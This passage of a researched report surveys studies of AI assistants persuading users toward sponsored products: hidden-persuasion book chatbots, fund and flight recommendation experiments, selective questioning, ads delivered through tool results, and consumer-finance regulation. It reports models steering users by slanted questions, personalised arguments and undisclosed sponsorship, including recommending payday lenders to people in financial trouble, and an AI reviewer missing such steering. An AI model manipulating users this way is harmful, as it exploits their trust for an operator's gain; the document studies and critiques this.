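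Chatbots told to hide their persuasion presented sponsored and other books more evenly. The gap in personalisation fell to 33 points and the gap in flat descriptions to 8, and sponsored descriptions were only 29 words longer than the others. The chatbots' success rate in persuading people also fell by 20.5 points, and differences in the eleven strategies account for about 12 of those points. But people still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance.

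### What readers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who had noticed some then identified the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

Most of the low scores come from people who suspected nothing. In the plain persuasion version, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books named by those who did were sponsored. In the hidden version, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of their answers were right. People who suspected the chatbot could usually tell what it was promoting, which is some evidence that a well-timed prompt to be suspicious could help.

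The labelled version is harder to interpret. Its participants had read a warning and seen the word "Sponsored" beside the books, yet their average score was only 35.1%. Some may have understood the labels without thinking the chatbot was biased. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed which books had labels but didn't connect the labels with the chatbot's arguments.

Labels did not clearly reduce the persuasion either. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a plausible range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Labels may therefore help a bit, but even a 12-point fall would leave the share choosing sponsored books far above 20%. The researchers also ran the labelled version a few weeks after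 the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, which weakens the comparison.

Labels might do so little here because the same author wrote the sponsored description and all the others. A reader can skip a sponsored result on a search page and judge the others as usual, but a reader who skips the labelled book in the chat is left with descriptions designed to make the alternatives look dull.

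### Whether the readers were worse off

Salvi and colleagues then let every participant choose between the book and $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and none of the differences was significant. People in the chat versions were more satisfied with the experience than people who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

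The researchers conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because people who were only giving in to pressure should have taken the cash more readily. That seems right, within limits. Persuaded readers were not obviously left with books they didn't want.

But the test can only detect a loss if the book's value to the reader falls from above $1 to below it. Suppose a reader alone would have chosen a book worth $4 to them, and the chatbot talks them into one worth $2. They would keep either book rather than take $1, so the test misses the $2 loss. A reader who values both books at 50 cents would take the dollar either way. About two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, which means many of them cannot have cared much which book they had.

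Participants also had to value the books before reading them, based partly on the chatbot's own descriptions. A glowing description could make someone willing to pay more for a book without making it any better to read. Equal keep rates are therefore consistent with a harmless nudge between similar books, but also with participants being disappointed once they read the books.

In the chat versions of the experiment, each search returned the five closest matches to the request, and the sponsored one was picked at random. Steering readers from one good match to another may have done them little harm. In the savings example, however, the operator promotes C because of its $50 fee, and C is a worse account for most people.

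The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion versions and by 3.2 points in the chat with placement only. The 1.2-point fall in the search version was not statistically significant. If about 35% of people kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their mind.

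People in the labelled version changed their minds as often as the others, although they had known about the sponsorship all along. The debriefing may have shown them how the persuasion worked, which the label had not. But people may also have rejected the book because they disliked learning that an experimenter had tried to manipulate them. The fall in the placement version somewhat supports this second explanation, because the chatbot had described every book neutrally in that version, so people had no slanted description to discount.

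### When the promoted option is worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether persuasion makes people choose badly by offering two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index but charged different fees. For any given amount invested, one fund always left the investor with more money, however the index performed. Books are a poor test of the same question because nobody can say for certain which book a reader should have picked.

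In an example with made-up fees, Fund X takes $1 from each payment and 10% of the final value, while Fund Y takes $5 and 6%. Before growth, someone who pays in $50 a month keeps $49 × 0.90 = $44.10 of each payment with X and $45 × 0.94 = $42.30 with Y. Growth multiplies both figures by the same amount, so X leaves them with more whatever the market does. For someone who pays in $200 a month, the figures are $179.10 for X and $183.30 for Y, so Y always leaves them with more. The two funds are equal at $95 a month. The better fund therefore depends on the size of the payment, although the choice can look like a matter of taste because each fund has one lower fee.

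When researchers told a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini to promote the better fund, the share of people who chose that fund rose by 23.6 percentage points compared with people who had no advice. When they told it to promote the worse fund, that share fell by 29.3 points. In another version, telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference.

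Greubel and colleagues also paid ordinary people to act as advisers, with a commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. The bank's chatbot did better than these advisers, by 9.9 points when it promoted the better fund and by 13.6 points when it promoted the worse one. People who reported working as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's results but still did worse.

A chatbot can therefore persuade people to choose something that is worse for them in every circumstance, which the book experiment could not establish. The disclosure result also matches the one for "Sponsored" labels. Knowing that a bank has an interest in the answer doesn't help people much if they can't work out the answer for themselves. The experiment is weaker evidence about easy choices, because the researchers deliberately made the better fund hard to spot.

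### Spending without a clear gain

The chatbots in these experiments all had instructions to promote something, but shopping assistants may also change what people spend without such instructions. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) compared ordinary online search with ChatGPT, Gemini and a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products. Each of the 265 participants had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep the change, according to the researchers' article in ProMarket.

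People who used any of the chatbots spent more than people who used search. The customised version increased spending the most, by more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. Products people bought with a chatbot's help had about the same Amazon ratings as the others.

Zac and Gal trace the extra spending to two causes. The chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more, while Amazon's own search favours best sellers. The customised version also used slightly warmer and more emotional language. It asked one participant who wanted a black T-shirt, "why not invest just a bit more" in something that would last longer.

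People who used the chatbots spent more than people who used search, even though they trusted their tool less and found the task harder. So the chatbots probably didn't increase spending by winning people's trust. The result fits the idea that they changed which shirts people saw.

It is less clear that the shoppers lost anything. Amazon ratings are a crude measure of quality, because buyers of a €6 shirt and buyers of a €12 shirt may expect different things when they give four stars. A shirt that lasts twice as long could be worth an extra euro, as the chatbot suggested. But the chatbot was instructed to promote more expensive products and would have made the suggestion however long the shirt lasted. On Klenk's account, that indifference makes the suggestion manipulative even if it is good advice.

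ChatGPT and Gemini without special instructions differ because nobody had asked them to raise spending. A preference for well-known brands may reflect how often those brands appear in the models' training text. This would be steering without a purpose, and checking the models' instructions would not reveal it.

### Arguments fitted to the user

Only personalisation was significantly linked to success among the book chatbots' promotional strategies. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested personalisation directly with 240 people in the US who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The company data were real but the names were hidden, and each company came with a case for investing and a case against.

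The researchers assigned the assistant one of the six possible rankings of the three companies by rotation, regardless of the participant's own ranking or which company was best. The assistant presented this ranking as its own judgement and defended it in six steps. It opened with the full ranking, argued for its first choice, compared first with second and second with third, restated its criteria, and summed up.

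For half the participants, the assistant tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age, income or household, and to values they had reported in a questionnaire. It might tell someone who valued security that they would rather own something that lasts than chase a quick profit. Separately, for half the participants, it matched its style to their personality, such as by writing more enthusiastically to extraverts. The order of the argument and the evidence about the companies stayed the same throughout.

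With the personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. A change could go in any direction, so the researchers also measured each ranking's distance from the assistant's, adding up how many places each company was out. A participant who ranked the companies B, A, C when the assistant argued for A, B, C was 2 away, because A and B were each one place out. The greatest possible distance was 4, and participants began 2.65 away on average. They moved 0.98 closer to the assistant without the personal arguments and 1.48 closer with them.

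Matching people's style had no reliable effect on their rankings. This is slightly reassuring, because a friendly manner is easy to produce and hard to forbid. It also suggests that the personal arguments had an effect beyond making the assistant pleasant to talk to.

People noticed the personal arguments. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the advice 5.57 on average for how tailored it was to them, compared with 3.39 for the others, and they also felt more influenced. But Rahman and colleagues found no reliable difference in how trustworthy, intelligent, likeable or correct people thought the assistant was. An operator that judged its assistant by user ratings would see almost no sign that it had become much more persuasive.

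People moved towards a ranking even when they could tell that the assistant was using their personal details to argue for it, but they could not tell that the ranking had been fixed in advance. On the hidden-influence account, knowing why an assistant favours a ranking matters more than knowing how it argues for it. A saver who knows that an assistant has tailored its answer may see this as good service, and become suspicious only on learning about the $50.

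Across the rotation, the assistant could find a link between a person's life and whichever of the six rankings the researchers gave it. A person's job and values would be good reasons for choosing a company if they favoured it over the others. But an argument that the assistant could make just as easily for every option can't help anyone decide between them, however well it fits the person.

Some of the other results are weaker. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved towards the assistant's view by about the same amount with and without personal arguments. People with less investment experience felt more influenced, but the difference in how far they changed their rankings was not reliable. Since every ranking was defensible, the experiment can't show that anyone ended up with a worse one.

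### Steering by questions

The researchers gave the assistant a profile of each participant. An assistant without one can build it by asking questions, and its choice of questions affects what goes into the profile. In the savings example, the question about a five-minute set-up gives the assistant a reason to recommend C before the interest rate has come up.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives a small numerical example of this. Two pairs of headphones have scores out of ten for three features, and two imaginary users weight those features differently.

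| | Feature left out of the question | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |
| First user's weights | 68% | 22% | 10% | |
| Second user's weights | 22% | 68% | 10% | |

Both pairs are within the users' budget of 160. Li calculates a pair's value to a user by multiplying each score by its weight, adding the results and dividing by ten. Li then subtracts the price difference divided by 400 (11/400 = 0.0275) from the more expensive pair's value.

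For the first user, A is worth 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760. The same sum for B, less the price penalty, gives 0.525. For the second user, A is worth 0.530 and B is worth 0.801. So A is clearly the better choice for the first user, and B for the second.

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both users truthfully answer "wearing comfort", because both give it more weight than battery life. A recommender given only this answer picks B for both, since B is much more comfortable and the batteries are equally good. The second user gets the best pair. The first loses 0.235, almost a third of A's value to them, because the question left out the feature they cared about most.

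The recommendation follows sensibly from the answer, and nobody has lied. But an auditor with the full transcript could not tell whether B was right for this user, because the two users' transcripts are identical. Asking about comfort and the missing feature would have distinguished the users.

Li then tested whether a language model would ask such questions. The model wrote one question for each of 40 simulated shopping cases under each of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off. The mild commercial instruction added that the platform would benefit from selling a particular product, but told the model to remain helpful. The targeted instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's greatest strength and leave out its rival's. A simulated user answered honestly. The same model then made the recommendation in a separate session, where it saw the products,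 the question and the answer, but not which product was sponsored.

The recommender chose the sponsored product in 70% of cases with the targeted instruction, up from 40% with neutral questions. The instruction made the outcome worse for the user in 12 of the 40 cases and better in none. All 12 were among the 24 cases where the sponsored product was not the user's best option. In the other 16, the sponsored product was the best option and the recommender chose it, so sales figures alone would not separate good recommendations from bad ones.

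The two products and the shopper's request were the same each time, and replacing the recommender with a simple statistical rule gave nearly the same results, so the recommender did not cause the problem. A more capable or more honest model would therefore not solve it if the model still received only one answer to a slanted question.

A check on the final recommendation can miss this kind of steering. Li had a language model review 20 of the targeted-question conversations, and it judged every recommendation consistent with the user's answer, even though the user had lost more than 0.05 on Li's scale in five of them. The reviewer did much better when it considered whether the question covered the important trade-off, and found that none of the 20 did.

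Li also tested a safeguard that let the recommender go ahead only if no user who might truthfully have given the same answer would lose more than 0.05. Otherwise, it had to ask a neutral question and rely on that. After targeted questions, only 16 of the 40 cases passed. The extra question reduced the average loss in the simulation to 0.0008, so the safeguard worked, but asking the neutral question at the start gave the same result. The safeguard also held back some correct recommendations.

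These results show that selective questions can steer a choice, but not how often they do so in real shops. Li simulated the users and made up the payoffs, so the loss of 0.235 doesn't measure money or satisfaction that anyone lost. Every product category also follows the same pattern, in which two products each lead on one feature and tie on a third. Real users can volunteer what the assistant didn't ask about, and someone who cares a lot about sound quality would probably mention it.

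The mild commercial instruction, which is closer to what an operator might write, changed none of the 40 choices. In 39 cases, the model still asked about both features that distinguished the products. In this test, one-sided questions appeared only when the instruction called for them, and an investigator could find such an instruction in the operator's files. But if automatic testing had picked the questions, as it can pick page layouts, there might be no such instruction.

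## When someone pays for the recommendation

No publisher paid for the sponsored titles in the book experiment. In a real shop, an option is usually sponsored because choosing it earns the assistant's operator money or some other benefit, as choosing account C earns the operator $50. Payment can affect an answer at any stage from training the model to the final ranking, even if the operator never tells the assistant to persuade anyone. The evidence it leaves is different at each stage.

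| Where payment enters | What could happen in the savings example | Where an investigator could look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate set | The assistant searches only banks that pay a fee | The list of banks it can search |
| Ranking | The fee counts towards each account's score | The scoring formula |
| Instructions | The operator tells the model to favour C | The operator's standing instructions |
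| Context | An advert for C sits in the text the model reads before it answers | A log of everything the model read |
| Training | The model earns a reward in training whenever a user opens C | Training records |

Ranking is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose the operator scores each account by the yearly interest on $10,000 plus some multiple of the fee it receives. A and B pay no fee, so they score 420 and 400. C scores 360 plus 50 times the multiple. If the operator counts a dollar of its fee as equal to a dollar of the user's interest, C scores 410 and moves from third place to second. C comes first once the multiple passes 1.2. At that point, interest still makes up most of every score, so the operator could truthfully call the list "based mainly on interest".

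Adverts in the context may come from someone other than the operator. Assistants often fetch information through outside tools, and a tool's owner can sell advertising space in its results. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver adverts through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. An operator whose assistant uses such a server might not know about the adverts or earn anything from them.

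A paid answer may not be noticeably worse than an unpaid one. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang et al., 2024) reports that telling models to serve adverts while answering lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. Someone who has found an assistant reliable for months would have little reason to suspect its advice on savings accounts.

### Twenty-three models and a sponsored flight

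In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond when payment is introduced through their instructions. The first version, dated 9 April 2026, covers 23 models and seven scenarios in which a company's interests conflict with a user's.

In the main experiment, each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its system prompt, which contained the operator's standing instructions, described a sponsorship agreement between the site and three airlines that the researchers had picked at random. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one with a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The user's job and circumstances suggested either a high or a low income.

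A large majority of the models tended to recommend the expensive sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. When users seemed poor, the models recommended it 48.6% of the time on average, and eight of the 23 did so more than half the time. Most models recommended it more often to users who seemed rich. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, which never recommended it to the poorer users, and only 2 for Claude Opus 4.5.

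Letting models reason before answering widened this difference. It raised the rate for richer users by 17.5 points on average and lowered it for poorer users by 9 points, although the decrease was within the margin of error.

Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth and the site's commission to see which of them the models responded to. They describe the chance that a model recommends the sponsored flight with a formula:

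chance = σ(α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. α is the model's basic leaning towards the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the user's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. A price difference of $750 is a quarter of the wealth of someone with $3,000 and a hundredth of the wealth of someone with $75,000, so under this formula a model can give less weight to overcharging the second person. But the formula treats the flights as equally good, so the expensive one is never the better choice for the user.

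Most models responded to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, though some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. An operator may therefore get most of the benefit just by mentioning that it has sponsors.

The models did not reliably protect users who were short of money. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, they still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When the user could afford neither, the rate rose to 31.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models held back in the first case because an unaffordable flight is unlikely to sell. That explanation would also fit the second result, since neither flight would sell, but it would mean the restraint had little to do with the user's welfare.

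### Interrupted purchases and undisclosed sponsors

In another experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the assistant to book it. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored alternative. If it did, GPT-4o judged whether the reply presented the sponsored flight as the better one, hid its price or failed to disclose the sponsorship. The table gives results for four of the models with reasoning switched on. In each cell, the first figure is for users who seemed poor and the second for users who seemed rich.

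| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Presented it as better | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100%, 100% | 93%, 97% | 38%, 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94%, 93% | 18%, 43% | 84%, 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66%, 93% | 3%, 34% | 74%, 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56%, 69% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The last two columns count only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. The first column is less certain for Claude Opus 4.5 because the paper's text gives 28% and 50%, which differ from the figures in its table.

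Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any model's replies. The newer models also rarely left out the price, though GPT-3.5 did so 92% of the time and the average across models was 21%. Models failed to disclose the sponsorship much more often, 65% of the time on average.

Of these four models, Grok promoted the sponsored flight hardest and disclosed the sponsorship most often. Claude Opus 4.5 never disclosed it in these conditions, but never presented the flight as better either. Disclosure matters most when the rest of the answer favours the sponsor, but an inspector who checked only for disclosure would rate Grok above Claude, even though Grok put more pressure on users to change their minds.

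Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an honest assistant would have presented the sponsored flight as better at most half the time, even ignoring its higher price. Grok's rate of about 95% therefore can't reflect the airlines' merits.

Wu and colleagues also tested two kinds of unnecessary promotion. When users asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it instead of holding back help to send business to a sponsor. Claude Opus 4.5 still mentioned a sponsored study service in 25% of its replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% and GPT-5.1 in none.

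In the other test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of replies. Every other model in this test did so more than 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini reached 100% in one condition.

### Whether the models just followed instructions

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, since they were instructed to treat some airlines as sponsors. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best for the user, that richer people may reasonably pay more for an airline they prefer, and that nobody asked the assistant about sponsorship.

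Wu and colleagues measured what an operator could get a model to do with a few lines of text. They did not find Grok or ChatGPT secretly selling flights to ordinary users. Their result is still useful because many companies build their own assistants on these models.

But obedience doesn't explain all the results. The system prompt in the payday loan test told models to promote the lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". A model that followed this literally would rarely recommend a payday loan to someone already in trouble. Wu and colleagues also told some models to act only in the customer's interests. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended it much less even when told to serve only the company.

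The point about richer travellers has some merit, because people do care which airline they fly. But it can't explain the overall pattern, because the researchers chose the sponsors at random and the schedules were similar. A rich traveller might have good reasons to pay double for a particular airline, but not for whichever one has a deal with the site.

The study has other limits. It used price as the main measure of the user's interests, and it did not test assistants with memory or tools to search for more flights. It also covered only prompting. An operator could instead train a model to favour sponsors, or use activation steering, which changes the model's internal calculations while it runs. Wu and colleagues note that activation steering takes little compute, but that the operator would first have to find the part of the model's internal activity that represents the sponsor.

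### Asking for a table first

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026; a different Maier from the critic of nudging) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. A keyword search counted 958 of their 1,000 replies as promoting payday lenders, along with all 200 replies from the OpenAI models, but these counts include a few replies that mentioned a lender only to warn against it.

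Their first attempt at the flight test gave a sponsored rate of 4.7% for a model that should have scored around 65%. The language model judging the replies had used up its word limit on private reasoning and returned no verdict, so every reply counted as "unclear". In another early run, the judge was given the assistant's private reasoning as well as its reply. Because the reasoning contained the word "sponsoring", the judge marked the assistant as having told the user about the sponsorship. This lowered the measured rate of concealment to 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. Neither mistake would have been obvious in a published table, so any single figure for how often a model favours sponsors should be read with some caution.

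Maier and colleagues then tested prompts users could type to avoid being steered. The most effective was a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. It cut the sponsored rate from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side, which makes it hard to justify recommending a flight that costs twice as much.

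This is a large effect for very little effort, but the user has to think to ask. A table also covers only the options the assistant has found. If the savings assistant has left out A, a neutral table of B and C will still look fair, and a user who chooses B from it will miss the account that pays most. Maier and colleagues do not think that informed users or comparison sites will solve the payday loan problem either, and say that a solution depends on safety training.

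### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company was also opening advertising sales in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

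The adverts appear, labelled, below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the Free plan and Go, the cheaper paid plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses them based on the current conversation, the advert itself and what the advertiser has asked for. If personalisation is on, it may also use past chats and memories. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI doesn't place adverts near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, but some financial companies can advertise if they meet its criteria. An advert for C could therefore appear below an answer that recommends A.

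OpenAI's account of how it ranks the adverts has changed. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would come first. By October, the help page listed both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction. Bids therefore affect which advert a user sees first. This is normal for online advertising and doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise about answers.

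OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence what ChatGPT writes. It says they run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the adverts. A user who wants to discuss one has to share it through a menu, and OpenAI says advertisers have no influence over that reply either. If the separation works as described, advertisers can't affect answers through the model's instructions or context.

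The conversation does, however, help determine which advert appears. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they dislike paperwork might get a sensible answer about interest rates, with an advert below it for an account with a quick sign-up. The answer would be independent of the advert, but the user would see the advert while deciding, and it would match a preference they had just expressed.

Most of the evidence that the separation works comes from OpenAI. In March 2026, the company reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This is weak evidence of independence, because trust ratings did not reveal the persuasion in the experiment with drug companies.

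Outsiders could partly test the promise. The Free plan lets users turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages and features, so researchers could put the same questions to accounts with and without adverts and compare the answers. A consistent difference in the products ChatGPT recommended would be a serious warning. But finding no difference wouldn't rule out an effect through training, because both accounts might use a model shaped by the same commercial goals.

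Researchers have so far looked more at who sees the adverts. In an audit published in August 2026 that used 91 simulated accounts, lower-income users were more likely to see adverts, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an analysis by three of the audit's four authors for the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, discusses who sees adverts on the free and low-cost plans (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). The audit's result differs from that of Wu and colleagues, who found that models mostly pushed the expensive flight on richer users. But seeing an advert below an answer is a different problem from getting a biased answer, so poorer users could see more adverts and still get fewer biased answers.

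### What rivals do

Other companies put adverts in AI products before OpenAI did. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing them in 2024 and that Microsoft added them to its Copilot assistant a few months later. By early 2026, adverts also appeared in Google's AI Mode for search and in Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot.

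Two days before OpenAI announced its test in January 2026, Google insisted that it had no current plans for adverts in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). That is weaker than a promise to keep adverts out. Google was also showing adverts in another of its AI products, so users who know the policy for one may easily get the other wrong.

Snyder recalls in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, an article for an advertising trade body, that OpenAI's biggest rivals presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials about the threat adverts posed to honest conversation. But an assistant that shows no adverts could still earn a commission when a user buys something through it. The savings assistant's $50 fee is such a commission. To reassure users about recommendations, a company would have to say whether any payment affects which options the assistant finds and how it ranks them.

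### Airline screens and loan rankings

Regulators faced a similar problem long before chatbots. In the early 1980s, US travel agents booked most flights through computer systems that airlines owned, such as American's Sabre and United's Apollo. These airlines could list their own flights above more convenient ones from competitors. A travel agent in a hurry might book from the top of the screen, and the traveller would never see the list. Someone whose AI shopping agent reads only the first page of results is in much the same position.

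In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, prohibited these reservation systems from using an airline's identity to order flights in their main displays. The systems had to apply the same criteria, such as departure time, to every airline. The rules restricted the bias itself rather than relying on warnings to travellers. The rules ended in 2004, after the airlines had sold their stakes in the systems.

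A rule like this is harder to write for an assistant. Flights have a few features that matter to almost everyone, and a screen has a definite order. An assistant can favour C through the questions it asks or by describing A dully, even if it lists the accounts in a neutral order. The same principle would still apply, since an operator can leave its fee out of the ranking formula just as an airline could leave out its name.

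In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that the site called its rankings objective even though companies could pay for higher places, and that it had published fake reviews. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle.

The deception case against LendEDU rested on what it had told its users. A site that sold its rankings without claiming to be objective would be harder to challenge this way. But the law on deception covers hotels and headphones as well as loans. Wu and colleagues suggest that assistants that conceal sponsorship might break it.

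### Reasonable reliance on a chatbot

Another US agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), dealt with sites that make no such claim. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) covers comparison tools and lead generators, which collect people's details and sell them to lenders. The circular explicitly includes chatbots that help people research, compare and choose financial products.

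The circular interprets the Consumer Financial Protection Act, a federal statute that bans "abusive" practices in consumer finance. One such practice is taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the consumer's interests. The company must also be covered by the statute, and the CFPB explains that a comparison tool can qualify by, for example, brokering credit or giving financial advice.

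Reasonable reliance is a consumer's justified trust that a service is working for them. According to the CFPB, the two main grounds for this trust are what a tool does, such as matching people with products based on information they have provided, and what its operator says. The operator might claim to be objective, or just stress its expertise, offer "research-based" rankings or promise to find the "right" product. Links to a trusted institution such as a university can strengthen the case for reasonable reliance, as can evidence that users tend not to understand that payments affect the results.

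An assistant that asks about someone's savings and then suggests an account seems to fit this description well. It acts as a helper even if it never claims to be impartial. The argument is less certain for a general-purpose assistant that says it doesn't give financial advice.

In the CFPB's view, people who use these tools generally want the product that is best for them, and steering them to a more expensive or less favourable one because it earns the operator more doesn't serve them. C would therefore be hard to defend for most savers, although someone who valued the quick sign-up might have reason to choose it.

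The operator takes unreasonable advantage when it uses people's trust to benefit itself, for example by favoring products that earn it higher fees. The benefit can also be indirect, such as useful data. The CFPB notes that, unlike in a case about "unfair" practices, enforcers do not have to prove substantial injury, though evidence of harm can strengthen their case. The concern is smaller if an operator accepts fees but ignores them when placing products.

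This standard avoids some difficulties in the philosophical accounts of manipulation, because nobody has to show that the operator meant to hide anything. It could therefore cover software that tests many layouts and keeps C on top because that earns the most, provided users reasonably relied on the tool. But it would not cover a model that favours well-known banks only because of its training text, since the operator gains nothing from the preference. If a comparison site takes the fee and the assistant's operator receives nothing, the site is the more natural target, even though the saver relied on the assistant.

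### The CFPB's examples

The circular's examples cover most of the methods in the savings case. They include putting a preferred product where people are more likely to see it, giving it a livelier design, making it reachable in fewer clicks, and calling it "featured" because someone paid. Another example is a tool that seems to cover the market but picks its options by what the operator earns, as the assistant does when it drops A from the list.

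Payment can make an answer depend on the date. In one example, a lender pays only if a tool sends it at least 1,000 applications within 14 days, and on day 13 the tool steers more people to that lender to reach the target. If C's bank set the same condition on its $50 fee, an operator with 990 applications on day 13 would need ten more to earn $50,000, so each of those ten would be worth $5,000 on average. Two savers could ask the same question a week apart and get different advice because of a contract neither knew about.

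The CFPB also describes a tool that learns a user's preferences through a survey, filters or a chatbot, then presents a product as a "match" even though another fits those preferences better. Asking people for their preferences suggests that their answers will determine the result. This example would also cover an assistant that recommends C after a user says "I want the highest rate."

It would be less useful against slanted questions. In the headphones example, the recommended pair was the best match for what the first user had said. A regulator could still argue that the operator had exploited the user's trust by choosing that question, but would have to make the comparison with the interests the user would have expressed if asked, which are harder to prove.

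Adverts that are clearly set apart from a tool's results fall outside the circular. The CFPB looks at whether paid content is completely separate on the screen and whether the operator presents it as a recommendation. ChatGPT's adverts seem to fall outside the circular, because they are labelled and appear below the answer. The circular would cover the assistant in the flight experiment, because it put the sponsored flight into the recommendation itself.

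### Disclosure and the withdrawal of the circular

Operators can object that disclosure should be enough. If a site discloses that lenders pay for their positions, users have no good reason to assume that the order reflects only their own interests. Payments also keep comparison tools free, and many users may prefer a free tool with some commercial bias to one they have to pay for.

This is a fair point about people who have understood the notice. The CFPB circular counts evidence that users don't understand the role of payments as a sign of reasonable reliance, which implies that evidence of understanding would weaken the case. But a notice doesn't prove that anyone understood it, and "Sponsored" labels had only a weak effect on people's choices in the book experiment. An operator that relies on disclosure should probably have to show that its users know what the payment changes.

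The objection about cost is weaker, because the CFPB left operators several ways to earn money. They can sell adverts clearly separated from the results, or take fees from banks without letting the fees affect the ranking. They might earn less this way than by selling the top position, but the extra money comes partly from customers who believe the product ranked first on merit.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew the circular along with dozens of other guidance documents. It is therefore no longer the agency's official reading of the law, and companies have less reason to expect the CFPB to bring such cases.

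The withdrawal did not change the statute, which still bans taking unreasonable advantage of consumers' reasonable reliance. The circular only advised enforcers on how to apply that ban and imposed no legal duties of its own. State attorneys general and state regulators can also enforce the statute, and could make the same argument against a company whose assistant ranked savings accounts by the fees banks paid it, though a court would not have to accept the CFPB's old interpretation. The statute covers only consumer finance, so a company that sold hotel recommendations through its assistant would fall outside it, but could still face a deception case like the one against LendEDU.

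## What trading-app data show about lists and alerts

Experiments with books, funds and flights end soon after people choose, so researchers learn little from them about how the choices turn out. Trading-app data fill part of this gap because the apps show lists, alerts and rewards to people investing their own money, and anyone can look up what a stock was worth a month later. Some apps also publish the rule for choosing the stocks on a list, which lets researchers compare stocks that just made the list with stocks that just missed it.

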